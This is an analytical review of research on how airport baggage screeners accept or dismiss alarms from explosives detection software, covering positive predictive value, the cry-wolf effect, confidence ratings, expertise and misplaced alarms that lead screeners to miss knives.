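Compliance across the three machines followed PPV, the share of alarms that are correct, rather than the number of false alarms. The standard machine produced four times as many false alarms on harmless bags as the part-time machine, yet compliance was nearly the same, at 28% and 32%. The low-alarm and part-time machines had the same false-alarm rate, but compliance was 48% with the low-alarm machine and 32% with the part-time one. This matches the 2019 abstract's conclusion that PPV explained compliance best.

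However, this comparison cannot separate the effect of PPV from that of hit rate. If two machines have the same false-alarm rate and scan the same bags, their PPVs can differ only if their hit rates do. The low-alarm machine found 60% of explosives and the part-time machine 21%. Screeners with the part-time machine could recognise most IEDs themselves and would have noticed that it left many of them unmarked. They may have accepted fewer of its alarms because it missed so many IEDs.

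Misses can't be the whole explanation, because the standard machine missed least and still had the lowest compliance. Its many false alarms may have cancelled out the advantage of its high hit rate, but that is close to saying that screeners respond to PPV, which combines the two. PPV is the simplest explanation for all three results, but the evidence doesn't establish that screeners generally behave this way, because there were only three machines and compliance rose partly for arithmetical reasons.

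How screeners learned the machine's accuracy also matters. The abstract of the 2020 article and CASRA's account do not mention what the researchers told them. In the group's 2022 and 2025 experiments, the researchers told screeners the machine's hit and false-alarm rates and gave them practice images with feedback after each, 56 in 2022 and 66 in 2025. If they did the same in 2020, compliance partly reflected what screeners were told, not only their experience of false alarms.

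However, screeners can't work out PPV from the two rates alone. They would also need to know how many bags contained explosives, and few people would attempt the calculation while looking at images. Practice with feedback could give them a rough impression of PPV instead. In the main part of the 2022 and 2025 experiments, screeners got no feedback, so they could judge which alarms had been false only from the images.

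### Evidence that seeing the threat matters

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues is evidence against learned distrust as the reason screeners dismiss alarms. It measured screeners' trust in the machine afterwards with a 12-item questionnaire. Trust did not correlate significantly with compliance with all alarms (r = −0.11), true alarms (r = −0.22) or false alarms (r = −0.03). A correlation of 1 would mean that trust and compliance rose together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. All three were slightly negative, so if anything, screeners with more trust accepted fewer alarms.

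This result makes it hard to treat compliance as a measure of how much screeners trust the machine, but it doesn't rule out distrust. Only 59 screeners completed the questionnaire, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.26 in either direction to be significant. People may also act on a suspicion that they wouldn't report on a form.

The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Screeners rated their trust in the machine at only about 3 out of 7, yet they accepted the large majority of its true alarms. The machine marked 75% of the IEDs, and system hit rates for IEDs were 90–93% in the three groups. Even if the machine had marked every IED that screeners missed, the group with the lowest hit rate would have dismissed only about 13% of the true alarms.

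The same figures are evidence against pure matching. In that experiment, 48 of the machine's 80 alarms were true, a PPV of 60%. If screeners had accepted 60% of alarms without looking at the image, they would have dismissed 40% of the true ones.

By contrast, there is good evidence that screeners dismiss true alarms because they can't see the threat. In 2020, screeners with the standard machine dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They found at least 79% of all IEDs, so they dismissed no more than about a quarter of the true alarms on those. Both kinds of alarm came from the same machine, with the same record of false alarms. Screeners recognised the parts of a complete bomb and did not need to rely on the red frame. They were also more confident in their answers about IEDs.

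The 2022 experiment directly tested the effect of image difficulty. Two groups of screeners worked with software that gave 12 true and 34 false alarms, so just over a quarter were true. One group saw easier images, with objects lying separately in trays, and the other saw harder images, with objects in packed bags. The bombs were difficult to recognise in both conditions.

| Images | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | All alarms accepted | Share of alarms that were true |
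|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 58% | 13% | 25% | 26% |
| Harder | 46% | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The figures for all alarms follow from those for true and false ones. In the group with easier images, compliance was within about a percentage point of PPV, as probability matching predicts. But these screeners accepted more than four times as large a share of the true alarms as of the false ones, so they were not accepting a quarter of alarms at random. Probability matching can't explain why compliance was lower in the group with harder images, where PPV was the same.

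The number of false alarms can't explain the difference between the groups, because both saw the same number. The groups differed statistically significantly in how many true alarms they accepted, but not in how many false ones. Harder images mainly made screeners worse at recognising true alarms. Huegli and colleagues nevertheless called this a more pronounced cry-wolf effect. They argued that screeners who can't tell which alarms are true still experience many false ones, and therefore comply less.

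That account combines two of the explanations, and a combination is probably right. Screeners mostly go by what they see when the image shows something recognisable, and otherwise have little to go on except how often such alarms have been true before. This would explain why the signs of matching in the 2019 abstract appeared particularly for difficult targets, and why screeners dismissed so many true alarms on bare explosives. If so, better training in recognising threats and a lower share of false alarms could each reduce dismissals.

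Matching is a poor strategy even when the image gives no information. If 30% of alarms are true, a screener who matches by accepting 30% at random is right 58% of the time, while one who dismisses every alarm is right 70% of the time. But missing an explosive is far worse than searching a harmless bag, so the sensible response is to accept every alarm, provided that the airport can cope with the searches. Accepting only some of them at random reduces security and saves only part of the work.

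### The share of true alarms at a real checkpoint

At an airport, only about 1–2% of images contain explosives, and nearly all of those are simulated. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore much lower than in the experiment, even if the machine performs equally well.

If ten of 1,000 bags contain an explosive, the standard machine marks on average 8.6 of those ten and 198 of the 990 harmless bags, so only about 4% of its alarms are true. The low-alarm machine marks six of the ten and 49.5 of the harmless bags, so about 11% of its alarms are true.

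| Machine | PPV in the experiment | PPV if 1% of bags contain explosives | PPV if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 4% | 8% |
| Low-alarm | 50% | 11% | 20% |
| Part-time | 30% | 4% | 8% |

These figures assume that the machine marks simulated explosives as often as it marked those in the experiment. Real explosives are so rare that PPV would be practically zero without simulated ones. If one bag in a million contained an explosive, the standard machine would raise about 230,000 false alarms for every true one.

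Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, made the general point that PPV is often low even for very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds. For screening, this makes a PPV of .5 a demanding target. Huegli and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the level below which screeners should have clear instructions on alarms, which in CASRA's version means sending every alarmed bag to secondary search. If 1% of bags contain explosives, the standard machine would need a false-alarm rate below 0.9% to reach that level:

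Required false-alarm rate = 0.86 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0087

If 2% of bags contain explosives, the limit is about 1.8%. Researchers expect the newer CT machines to have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is well above that limit. The PPV would then be 14% at a prevalence of 1%, and 25% at 2%. Staff would have to do far fewer searches than with the standard machine, but most alarms would still be false.

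The experiments show that screeners can recognise some threats, and at a real checkpoint they would probably still accept most alarms on an obvious bomb. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they accept only 4% of alarms or dismiss 96% of true ones. Bare explosives are a greater worry, because screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on them even when 30% of all alarms were true. No published experiment appears to have measured how screeners respond when only 4% of alarms are true.

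The rarity of threats may itself make screeners more likely to dismiss true alarms. The National Academies committee warned that a high false-alarm rate might make screeners less likely to identify a real threat, because they had come to expect harmless causes. But the two studies it cited as examples dealt with how people miss rare targets, not with false alarms from a machine. Rare threats and frequent false alarms occur together at a checkpoint, so if screeners there dismissed true alarms, it would be hard to tell which was responsible. In the 2020 experiment, explosives seem to have been equally common with all three machines, so their rarity can't explain the differences in compliance.

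### What airports gain from dismissals

Screeners also dismissed most of the false alarms, which is the reason for letting them override the machine. In the 2020 experiment, the standard machine alarmed on 20% of harmless bags and the other two on 5%, but screeners dismissed enough of these alarms that the system false-alarm rates were similar for all three and only slightly higher than when screeners worked without any software.

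In the 2022 experiment, screeners dismissed 87% of false alarms on the easier images and 92% on the harder ones. If the standard machine raises 198 false alarms in 1,000 bags and screeners at a busy checkpoint dismiss 90% of them, staff would have to search about 20 harmless bags because of an alarm, instead of 198.

The standard machine marked 86% of bare explosives, but screeners dismissed about half of those alarms, so only about 43% went to search because of an alarm. Even if screeners had found every one the machine missed, the total would have been about 57%. A low-alarm machine finds 60% if staff search every bag it marks, and it sends only 5% of harmless bags to search. The standard machine's higher hit rate was therefore of little use for bare explosives once screeners could dismiss its alarms.

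Dismissals did much less harm with IEDs, because screeners accepted most of the true alarms and found many of the bombs that the machine had missed. The trade-off therefore depends on which threats an authority worries about most, and averaging over all explosives would hide the difference.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The 2020 article lists all three researchers at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland, but CASRA, which Schwaninger chairs, describes the experiment as its own. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2015) presents the university's security research team alongside APSS Software and Services, a security software company. CASRA also sells the training software X-Ray Tutor, and its *News & Newsletter* page mentions FraSec, a large security company at German airports, in promoting it. The 2025 experiment ran on X-Ray Tutor.

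These ties are a reason to want replications, but the results don't obviously serve the group's interests. A supplier of training software might prefer to find that trained screeners handle alarms well. The group instead found that they dismiss many true alarms, and it recommends taking that decision away from them. The larger problem is that the same people designed the tasks, chose the images and interpreted the results. If their simulated false alarms are easier or harder to dismiss than real ones, every experiment could share the fault. In the 2022 and 2025 studies, experts placed the red frames by hand, so the frames reflected their idea of what a machine would mark.

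The laboratory also differs from a checkpoint in ways that could shift the results in either direction. In the 2025 experiment, 24% of images contained a prohibited item, compared with 2–4% at airports, and Huegli and colleagues note that rarer targets might have made detection worse. They also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates. This is a common way to remove people who did not take a test seriously, but at an airport, such screeners may be the ones who miss an explosive.

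Missing a bomb in an experiment harms nobody. At work, screeners know that a dismissed alarm might be real, and that the airport may be testing them with a projected image or a covert test. This could make them accept more alarms than they would in an experiment, while a long queue or years of false alarms could make them accept fewer. A session of 60 to 90 minutes can't reproduce these pressures. Without figures from airports, nobody outside the authorities can tell which effect is stronger.

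## Whether the right alarms are dismissed, and what confidence shows

There are two ways to measure how accurately screeners dismiss alarms. One is the share of dismissals that are correct, meaning the bag held no explosive. The other is the share of true alarms that screeners accept, sending the bag to secondary search. An airport could truthfully report that 95% of dismissals were correct while its screeners let through half of the explosives that the machine had marked.

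### Why the two measures differ

The share of correct dismissals depends on the screener, but also on PPV, the share of alarms that are true:

Share of dismissals that are correct = (1 − PPV) × *F* ÷ ((1 − PPV) × *F* + PPV × *T*)

Here *F* and *T* are the shares of false and true alarms, respectively, that the screener dismisses. The share of true alarms that the screener does not dismiss is 1 − *T*, so PPV has no effect on it.

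When explosives are rare, the share of alarms that are true (PPV) is close to zero, so nearly every dismissal is correct, whatever the screener does. The share of correct dismissals is therefore informative only when compared with 1 − PPV, the share a screener would get right by dismissing every alarm without looking at the image. If 90% of alarms are false, that screener would be right 90% of the time.

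The share of true alarms that a screener upholds can also mislead. A screener who accepts every alarm misses none of the explosives the system flags but avoids no unnecessary searches, so an authority also needs to know how many false alarms the screener dismisses.

### Bombs in electronic devices

Both measures can be calculated from the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, which tested 100 certified cabin baggage screeners at an international airport. The analysis covered 98 of them because two had received the same participant number by mistake. Every prohibited item was built into an electronic device. European rules let passengers leave electronics in their bags if the machine meets a certain standard. This speeds up the checkpoint but makes the images harder to read, and the researchers wanted to know how it affects detection.

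The screeners were randomly assigned to three groups. One group saw the devices in trays without software. Another saw the devices in trays with red frames from a simulated machine. The third group had the same kind of software but saw the devices inside packed bags. Each screener judged 384 images and had up to 15 seconds for each. Bombs, guns and knives appeared in 16 images each, and the other 336 were harmless. The software marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the harmless images. It never marked an image with a gun or knife, so there were no miscues.

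For an average screener, who faced 46 alarms, the acceptance rates of 58% and 46% for true alarms and 13% and 8% for false ones give the following counts.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed, out of 12 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| False alarms dismissed, out of 34 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of dismissals that were correct | 85% | 83% |
| Share of true alarms that survived | 58% | 46% |

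A screener who dismissed all 46 alarms would have been right 74% of the time, so accuracy rates of 85% and 83% are only 11 and 9 percentage points better than dismissing every alarm.

At an airport, the share of correct dismissals would be higher still. If 1% of bags held bombs like these and the machine performed as it did in the experiment, 10,000 bags would produce 75 true alarms and 891 false ones. If screeners also accepted the same shares of true and false alarms as in the experiment, which is untested when bombs are this rare, about 96% of dismissals would be correct with devices in trays and about 95% with devices in bags. If they dismissed every alarm without looking, 92% would be correct. Screeners would still dismiss about 32 of the 75 true alarms (42%) with devices in trays and about 41 (54%) with devices in bags.

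The machine's overall accuracy has the same weakness. Huegli and colleagues report it as 90% in one place and 83% in another, and the same verdicts can produce both figures. The machine marked 12 of the 16 bombs and left 334 of the 368 images without a bomb unmarked, so it was right about 346 of the 384 images, or 90%. The 83% appears to be the average of its accuracy on images with a bomb (75%) and on images without one (91%). A machine that never alarmed would score 96% by the first method and 50% by the second.

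The experiment's false alarms were also unusual in that all 34 fell on images of electronic devices, although only 48 of the 336 harmless images showed one. The software therefore marked 71% of the harmless devices and 75% of the devices that contained a bomb, so a red frame gave the screener almost no information about whether a device contained a bomb. Screeners must have relied mostly on the image itself to tell true alarms from false ones.

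With devices in trays, screeners who had the software found more bombs than those without it, but they also rejected nearly twice as large a share of harmless images. The frames may have made screeners more suspicious of devices in general without showing them which ones held bombs. At an airport, many false alarms fall on food and toiletries, which are probably easier than harmless devices to distinguish from a device containing a bomb. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well screeners tell true alarms from false ones at work.

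It may also overestimate how often screeners accept an alarm for the right reason. Screeners only had to say whether the bag was acceptable, so if they rejected an alarmed bag because of a harmless object elsewhere in it, that counted as accepting the alarm. In their 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues had screeners click on the object they suspected, and counted an alarm as accepted only if the screener clicked on the object it had flagged.

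### Less skill, or more readiness to dismiss?

The fall from 58% to 46% looks like a failure to recognise bombs in crowded images. But screeners with the harder images accepted fewer false alarms as well, which suggests that they had become readier to dismiss alarms of either kind. The measure d′ describes how well someone tells true alarms from false ones. A second measure, the response criterion *c*, describes which answer the person leans towards:

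c = −½ × (z(share of true alarms accepted) + z(share of false alarms accepted))

A criterion of zero means no leaning, and a positive one means that the screener leans towards dismissing. The group averages give these values:

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| z(true alarms accepted) | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| z(false alarms accepted) | −1.13 | −1.41 |
| d′ | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.75 |

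On these figures, both groups distinguished true alarms from false ones about equally well, but the group with harder images dismissed alarms more readily. Huegli and colleagues similarly concluded that screeners were more inclined to call a bag suspicious when the images were easier. Screeners showed the same tendency on harmless images without an alarm, rejecting 9% when devices were in trays and 3% when devices were in bags.

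The calculation is approximate because it uses group averages, and averaging screeners who differ in how readily they dismiss alarms usually understates their individual d′. The averages are also imprecise because each screener saw only 12 true alarms. At the extremes of the published confidence intervals, d′ could range from about 1.0 to 1.8 with devices in trays and about 1.0 to 1.7 with devices in bags. These ranges are wide enough that a real difference in skill could easily go undetected.

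d′ also assumes that true alarms vary as much as false ones in how suspicious they look. If true alarms varied one and a half times as much, *d*ₐ, a related measure that allows for the difference, would be about 1.1 with devices in trays and 1.0 with devices in bags. The harder images would then have slightly reduced screeners' skill as well as making them more willing to dismiss alarms.

Clutter can reduce skill in other settings. *Detecting bombs in hold baggage* (2025), by Latscha and colleagues, compared how well screeners decide with two- and three-dimensional images once the machine has alarmed. In the study, 51 hold baggage screeners judged 256 images, half of which contained a bomb. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026) reports that, with either kind of image, they were worse at telling bags with bombs from harmless ones when the bags were cluttered. The hold baggage result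 is better evidence about clutter in general than the 2022 experiment, because the same screeners judged cluttered and uncluttered bags, whereas the 2022 experiment compared different groups of people. The study also suggests that careful dismissals take longer, since three-dimensional images increased inspection time mainly for cluttered bags that were harmless.

The distinction affects what an airport should do about true alarms that screeners dismiss. If screeners can't tell true alarms from false ones, they need training or better images. If they can tell them apart as well as before but have become readier to dismiss alarms, a stricter instruction could keep many true alarms from being dismissed, though screeners would also dismiss fewer false ones.

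### The price of caution

A screener whose skill stays the same can accept more true alarms only by accepting more false ones. With a d′ of 1.3, and on the same assumptions, the two shares would go together like this:

| True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|
| 46% | 8% |
| 58% | 14% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 95% | 63% |

The top two rows are close to what the two groups did. To let through only one in ten of the marked bombs, screeners would have to send about half of the false alarms to search. Telling screeners to be careful would therefore undo much of the reduction in searches that makes dismissals attractive.

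A screener who tries to be right as often as possible would instead dismiss more alarms. With bombs in 1% of bags, a screener with a d′ of 1.3 would answer the most alarms correctly, about 93%, by accepting only about 11% of true alarms and fewer than 1% of false ones. A screener who accepted 58% of true alarms and 13% of false ones would be right only about 85% of the time but would stop five times as many marked bombs. In the experiment, both groups answered about 80% of alarms correctly, although the group with devices in its bags dismissed more bombs. An airport that judged screeners by their share of correct answers would encourage them to dismiss true alarms.

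### What confidence ratings show

One possible compromise is to let screeners dismiss an alarm only when they are sure it is false. This would help if confident dismissals were right more often than hesitant ones.

In the 2020 experiment with three simulated machines, Huegli and colleagues also measured screeners' confidence. It was high for IEDs, which screeners detected well without a machine's help, and lower for bare explosives, which they detected less well. In CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), Huegli connects this with earlier research on automation. People who perform well without help are more confident and rely more on their own judgement, while people who perform less well gain more from a reliable machine.

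When the machine alarmed, greater confidence went with fewer overrides. Screeners accepted more alarms on IEDs than on bare explosives, which Huegli attributes partly to their greater confidence about IEDs. They were less sure about bare explosives, yet they still dismissed about half of the standard machine's true alarms on them.

These averages combine the answers of screeners who found the explosive with those of screeners who missed it, so they don't show how confident a screener was when dismissing a true alarm. A screener who mistakes a block of explosive for food may be quite certain, while another may suspect that something is wrong but dismiss the alarm because so many earlier ones were false. A rule that flags low confidence would catch only the second screener's error.

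Research on other tasks gives some reason to think that confidence is related to accuracy. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, cite studies of cognitive tasks in which confidence and performance correlated at between 0.32 and 0.62. These correlations are moderate, and they don't show whether a screener's confident dismissals are safer than the same screener's hesitant ones.

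None of the four experiments tests whether screeners' confidence differs between the true and false alarms they dismiss. Chavaillaz and colleagues asked for a single confidence rating at the end of the session, and the published results from 2020 compare confidence between types of explosive. Huegli and colleagues had screeners rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after every image in the 2022 and 2025 experiments, but did not analyse the ratings for either article. The 64 screeners who worked with software in 2022 dismissed roughly 370 true alarms and 1,950 false ones, so the data for a first answer already exist.

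An analysis of those ratings would need to report how many true alarms screeners upheld, not only the share of dismissals that were correct. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags with devices in trays, suppose that screeners feel sure about 80% of their correct dismissals and 60% of their wrong ones (both percentages are invented).

| | False alarms dismissed | True alarms dismissed | Share of dismissals that are correct |
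|---|---|---|---|
| Screener is sure | 620 | 19 | 97% |
| Screener is unsure | 155 | 13 | 92% |

If screeners had to send a bag to search whenever they were unsure, the share of true alarms that lead to a search would rise from 58% to 75%, with 155 extra searches of harmless bags. The share of dismissals that are correct would rise only slightly from an already high level, so that measure alone makes the rule seem hardly worthwhile. Even with the rule, screeners who felt sure would still let through 19 of the 75 marked bombs. The rule could also change the confidence ratings, because a screener with a long queue would have a reason to rate themselves as sure more often.

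### Experts and novices

Experienced screeners might dismiss alarms more accurately because they read images better or because they have learned when to trust the machine. Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students with no screening experience, after excluding one student whose detection was unusually poor. The participants looked for guns and knives, not explosives, in greyscale images, half of which contained one. Half of each group could use an automated aid and choose how much help it gave, from none to a red frame around the suspected item. The aid never missed a gun or knife, but only three quarters of its alarms were correct.

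| | Certified screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| d′ without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| d′ with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Confidence in their own ability (1–10), both conditions | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Alarms accepted (compliance) | 76% | 58% |
| Clear verdicts accepted (reliance) | 96% | 88% |

The aid helped the students and made almost no difference to the screeners. The screeners accepted more of its alarms and more of its clear verdicts than the students did, though Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the opposite. The screeners accepted 76% of its alarms, close to the 75% that were right. The researchers suggested that screeners could judge the aid's reliability better and used it to confirm their own decisions, while students used it as a guide, but they did not ask the participants how they had used it.

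A simpler possible explanation is that the screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did because they were better at telling which bags held threats. The values for d′ and the criterion imply that, with the aid, screeners found about 84% of the guns and knives and students about 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points nearly matches the 18-point gap in compliance. The aid never missed a threat, so every bag it cleared was harmless, and the students' reliance of 88% means only that they wrongly rejected 12% of those bags.

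Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never switched it on, and the researchers left them out of the compliance and reliance figures. The 76% therefore covers only screeners who chose to use the aid. Airport screeners usually can't switch the alarms off, and those who would like to may be the ones who dismiss most of them.

Experience may be less of an advantage with explosives. Most people know the shape of a gun or knife from everyday life or films, and Chavaillaz and colleagues warned that screeners might use the aid more as students did if the threats were harder to recognise. The certified screeners in the 2022 experiment, who judged alarms on bombs in electronic devices, had a d′ of about 1.3, roughly the average for the students who looked for guns and knives. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the low d′ shows that the screeners could get little information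 from those images.

Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a four-year study of 5,717 screeners in which computer-based training greatly improved detection up to about 50 hours, with smaller gains after that. The study measured how well people find threats in X-ray images, so it does not establish that the same training teaches them which alarms to dismiss. About half of the screeners in Huegli and colleagues' 2022 study had more than a year's experience, but the paper did not report whether these screeners dismissed fewer true alarms. In 2025, Huegli and colleagues suggested comparing experienced and inexperienced screeners in future research.

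### What screeners say about trust

Screeners' stated trust in a machine is a poor predictor of whether they accept its verdicts. In the 2022 experiment, trust correlated only weakly with accepting alarms and with accepting clear verdicts (reliance). The correlation with reliance was 0.14 for all images without an alarm, 0.20 for those that contained a target and 0.13 for harmless ones. None was statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.20 would mean that trust accounted for only 4% of the variation in reliance.

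Chavaillaz and colleagues found that students who trusted the aid more also accepted more of its alarms, with a correlation of 0.56. For certified screeners, the correlation was −0.06. With only 15 students and 12 screeners in this analysis, the difference between the correlations is not statistically significant. A real difference would make sense, because people who can't judge the image well would have to decide whether to believe the machine.

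Average trust doesn't predict acceptance across experiments either. Participants rated their trust in the 2019 experiment's aid at 4.1 out of 7. On the same questionnaire, the machine in the 2025 experiment scored only about 3, yet screeners accepted most of its true alarms. Huegli and colleagues think trust was lower in 2025 because that machine missed some bombs, while the 2019 aid missed none.

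## Why dismissing an alarm is not the same as clearing the bag

A screener who releases an alarmed bag based on the image decides with one button press that both the marked area and the whole bag are harmless. Usually both are, but in a miscue only the marked area is. For example, if the machine puts a red frame around a piece of cheese in a cabin bag that also holds a knife, the screener can correctly judge the cheese harmless and still let the knife on board.

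Measures of how accurately screeners dismiss explosives alarms do not capture this error, because they count only explosives as threats. A single button press also does not show whether the screener searched the rest of the bag and overlooked the knife or never searched it.

### An experiment with misplaced alarms

In their 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested whether miscues from explosives detection software make screeners miss guns and knives. They recruited 112 cabin baggage screeners at one international airport and analysed the results of 99, after excluding six with incomplete data and seven with unusually low detection rates.

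Each screener judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated machine alarmed on 48 of the bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and on 32 of the 470 images without a bomb, a false-alarm rate of 7%. The three groups differed only in where those 32 false alarms fell.

| Group | Incorrect alarms on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with a gun | Miscues on bags with a knife | Bombs found | Trust in the machine (1–7) |
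|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 2.9 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% | 3.0 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% | 3.0 |

The knife detection rate was about 8 percentage points lower in both groups with miscues than in the group without them. Bomb detection and trust did not differ significantly among the groups.

The researchers had expected knife detection to suffer more than gun detection, because guns are larger and vary less in shape. Screeners with only miscues found guns about as well as those with only ordinary false alarms. But screeners who encountered both kinds of incorrect alarm found significantly fewer guns than those with only ordinary false alarms, a result the article's abstract omits.

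The miscues had this effect even though the researchers had warned all the screeners before the test that an alarm might be wrong while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the image. The researchers did not tell them how often this would happen.

Screeners in all three groups accepted far more correct alarms than incorrect ones, so most could tell when a frame marked a harmless object. Those in the miscues-only group accepted the fewest incorrect alarms, yet they missed more knives than the group without miscues. Huegli and colleagues take the low acceptance as a sign that screeners recognised the miscues and adjusted to them. Part of it may also be due to how acceptance was counted. Screeners accepted an alarm by clicking on the marked object, so a screener who found the knife and clicked only on that did not count as accepting the alarm.

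The clicking rule affects the knife results too. If a screener rejected a bag because of the marked area but did not click on the knife, the researchers counted the knife as missed, although an airport would have sent the bag to secondary search. The 8 points may therefore include some of these bags.

### How many knives miscues might cost

The 8-point loss is an average over all 32 knife images, but only 16 of them carried a miscue in the miscues-only group. If the whole loss fell on those 16, the detection rate for them dropped by about 16 percentage points. In the group with both kinds of incorrect alarm, only eight knife images carried a miscue, so a similar overall loss would mean a drop of about 32 points if it all fell on those eight.

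Miscues did twice as much harm in one group as in the other, which is odd. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscues-only group learned to keep searching after an incorrect alarm, because there was always something else to find, while the mixed group had no such rule to learn. But the practice images contained only four guns and four knives, so screeners had little chance to learn the rule beforehand, and the main test gave no feedback. Alternatively, unpredictable alarms may have made screeners worse on images without a frame as well. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two groups with miscues did not differ significantly on guns or knives.

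The published averages can't settle this. The groups saw the same knives, so the researchers could compare how often screeners found a particular knife with and without a frame on the image, but the article does not report that comparison.

The 2022 experiment provides no evidence about miscues, because its machine never alarmed on an image with a gun or knife. Huegli and colleagues called it "good news" that the software had not affected the detection of guns and knives, and took this to suggest that it did not impair screeners' attention to them. Their result supports that conclusion only for images without an alarm. It is also weak evidence against the idea that frames on some bags make screeners careless about knives in others.

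Miscues would affect a much smaller share of knives at an airport than in the 2025 experiment, where a quarter or a half of the knives came with one. If a machine with a false-alarm rate of 7% alarms as often on bags with a knife as on other bags, about seven in every 100 bags with a knife would have a miscue. If detection fell by 16 points on those seven, screeners would miss roughly one more knife per 100. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would miss about three more. Huegli and colleagues call the 8-point difference in the experiment substantial for security, but it reflects the experiment's higher share of miscues.

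However, each miscue might do more harm at an airport. In the miscues-only group, every alarm, correct or incorrect, fell on a bag with a prohibited item. At a checkpoint where 2% of bags held a gun or knife, only about one incorrect alarm in fifty would be a miscue. Screeners there learn from experience that when the frame marks a harmless item, the bag is nearly always harmless. Huegli and colleagues also expect miscues to mislead screeners more when prohibited items are as rare as they are at airports. The figure of one extra missed knife per 100 is therefore rough and quite possibly too low.

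### Students, radiologists and screeners

Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan found a much larger effect in *Effects of Automation Failure in a Luggage Screening Task* (2005). As Huegli and colleagues describe it, students searched greyscale X-ray images for knives, using an aid that marked the suspected location. Correct marks helped, especially if the aid was highly reliable, but the students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place.

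Huegli and colleagues suggest that miscues did less harm in the 2025 experiment because colour makes some prohibited items stand out from their surroundings. Goh and colleagues' images had no colour, and neither did those in earlier research on radiologists searching for breast cancer, where misplaced marks also had larger effects than in the 2025 experiment. Radiologists are experts at their own task, so expertise alone evidently doesn't protect people from misplaced marks, and the professionals' training may not explain the smaller effect in 2025.

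The students' aid also searched for knives, as the students did. A mark in one place implied that the aid had found no knife elsewhere, so a student who trusted it had some reason to stop. Explosives software implies nothing about knives, and a trained screener knows that. The two studies also look further apart than they are, because the students' result is only for images with a miscue, while the 8 points average marked and unmarked knives together.

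### Why a frame might interrupt the search

Huegli and colleagues propose that the frame draws attention away from the rest of the image, or that screeners stop searching once they have dealt with it. They base this partly on research into what radiologists call satisfaction of search, in which people who have found one target in an image are more likely to miss another. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of work on the effect.

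The original explanation was that people feel they have finished and stop too early. According to *How did I miss that?* (2017), a paper on unexpected findings in medical images, later radiology research showed that this was wrong. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, acknowledge that test results have been mixed but report evidence of early stopping in a new task. Their participants searched cluttered nature scenes for half-transparent faces, some easier to see than others.

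Even if people do stop searching early after finding a target, a screener who dismisses an alarm has found nothing. A radiologist who spots a fracture has a diagnosis to report, but the screener has only ruled out one suspicion and still has to check the rest of the bag. Another explanation is that finding one target prepares people to look for similar things, so they overlook a different kind. This fits miscues better, and *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (2023) lists it among the main candidates. A screener who has just examined a block of organic material for signs of a bomb may keep looking for bomb parts and miss a blade.

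Experiments with conspicuous distractors are a closer parallel, since a distractor, like a miscue, is not a target. Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, tracked participants' eyes during a simple search task. When a conspicuous distractor was present, participants made fewer eye movements before answering that there was no target, and they searched less of the display. They also avoided looking at the distractor, so it shortened their search without holding their gaze. Screeners can't avoid looking at a red frame, because they have to judge what is inside it.

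Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account of these results in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*. They found that the pattern reversed when the distractor shared features with the target. They argue that the distractor quickly supplies evidence for an answer, rather than making people settle for less evidence. If so, a frame around something that plainly isn't a weapon might push a screener towards releasing the bag, while one around something suspicious might prolong the search.

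The screener may also see the knife and misjudge it. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the computer had marked the wrong place. They had found the mass, so the misplaced mark seems to have affected their decision as well as their search. The same laboratory found this effect in some of its other experiments but not all.

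### What would test the explanation

Response times in the 2025 experiment did not differ between the groups, whether or not the image contained a prohibited item. This is weak evidence against early stopping, because Huegli and colleagues compared median times, which a few hurried decisions per screener would barely change. The time spent examining the frame could also offset the time saved by skipping the rest of the bag. A better test would use only missed knives and compare how quickly screeners released those bags with and without a frame.

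The study did not use eye tracking, which Huegli and colleagues suggest for future research. Shaikh and colleagues used it to separate misses in which the participant never looked at the target from those in which the participant looked at it but did not detect it. Distractors increased both. If miscued screeners never look at the knife, the frame has either cut their search short or diverted it, and measuring how much of the bag they searched before answering would help show which. If they look at it but still miss it, telling them to search the whole bag would not help much.

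Researchers could also delay the frame until the screener has searched the bag. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) tested this with mammograms. Participants searched each image without help, then saw the computer's marks and could change their answer. They missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the marks from the start, with little or no increase in false alarms. If screeners also found more knives this way, that would be good evidence that showing the frame early interrupts the search.

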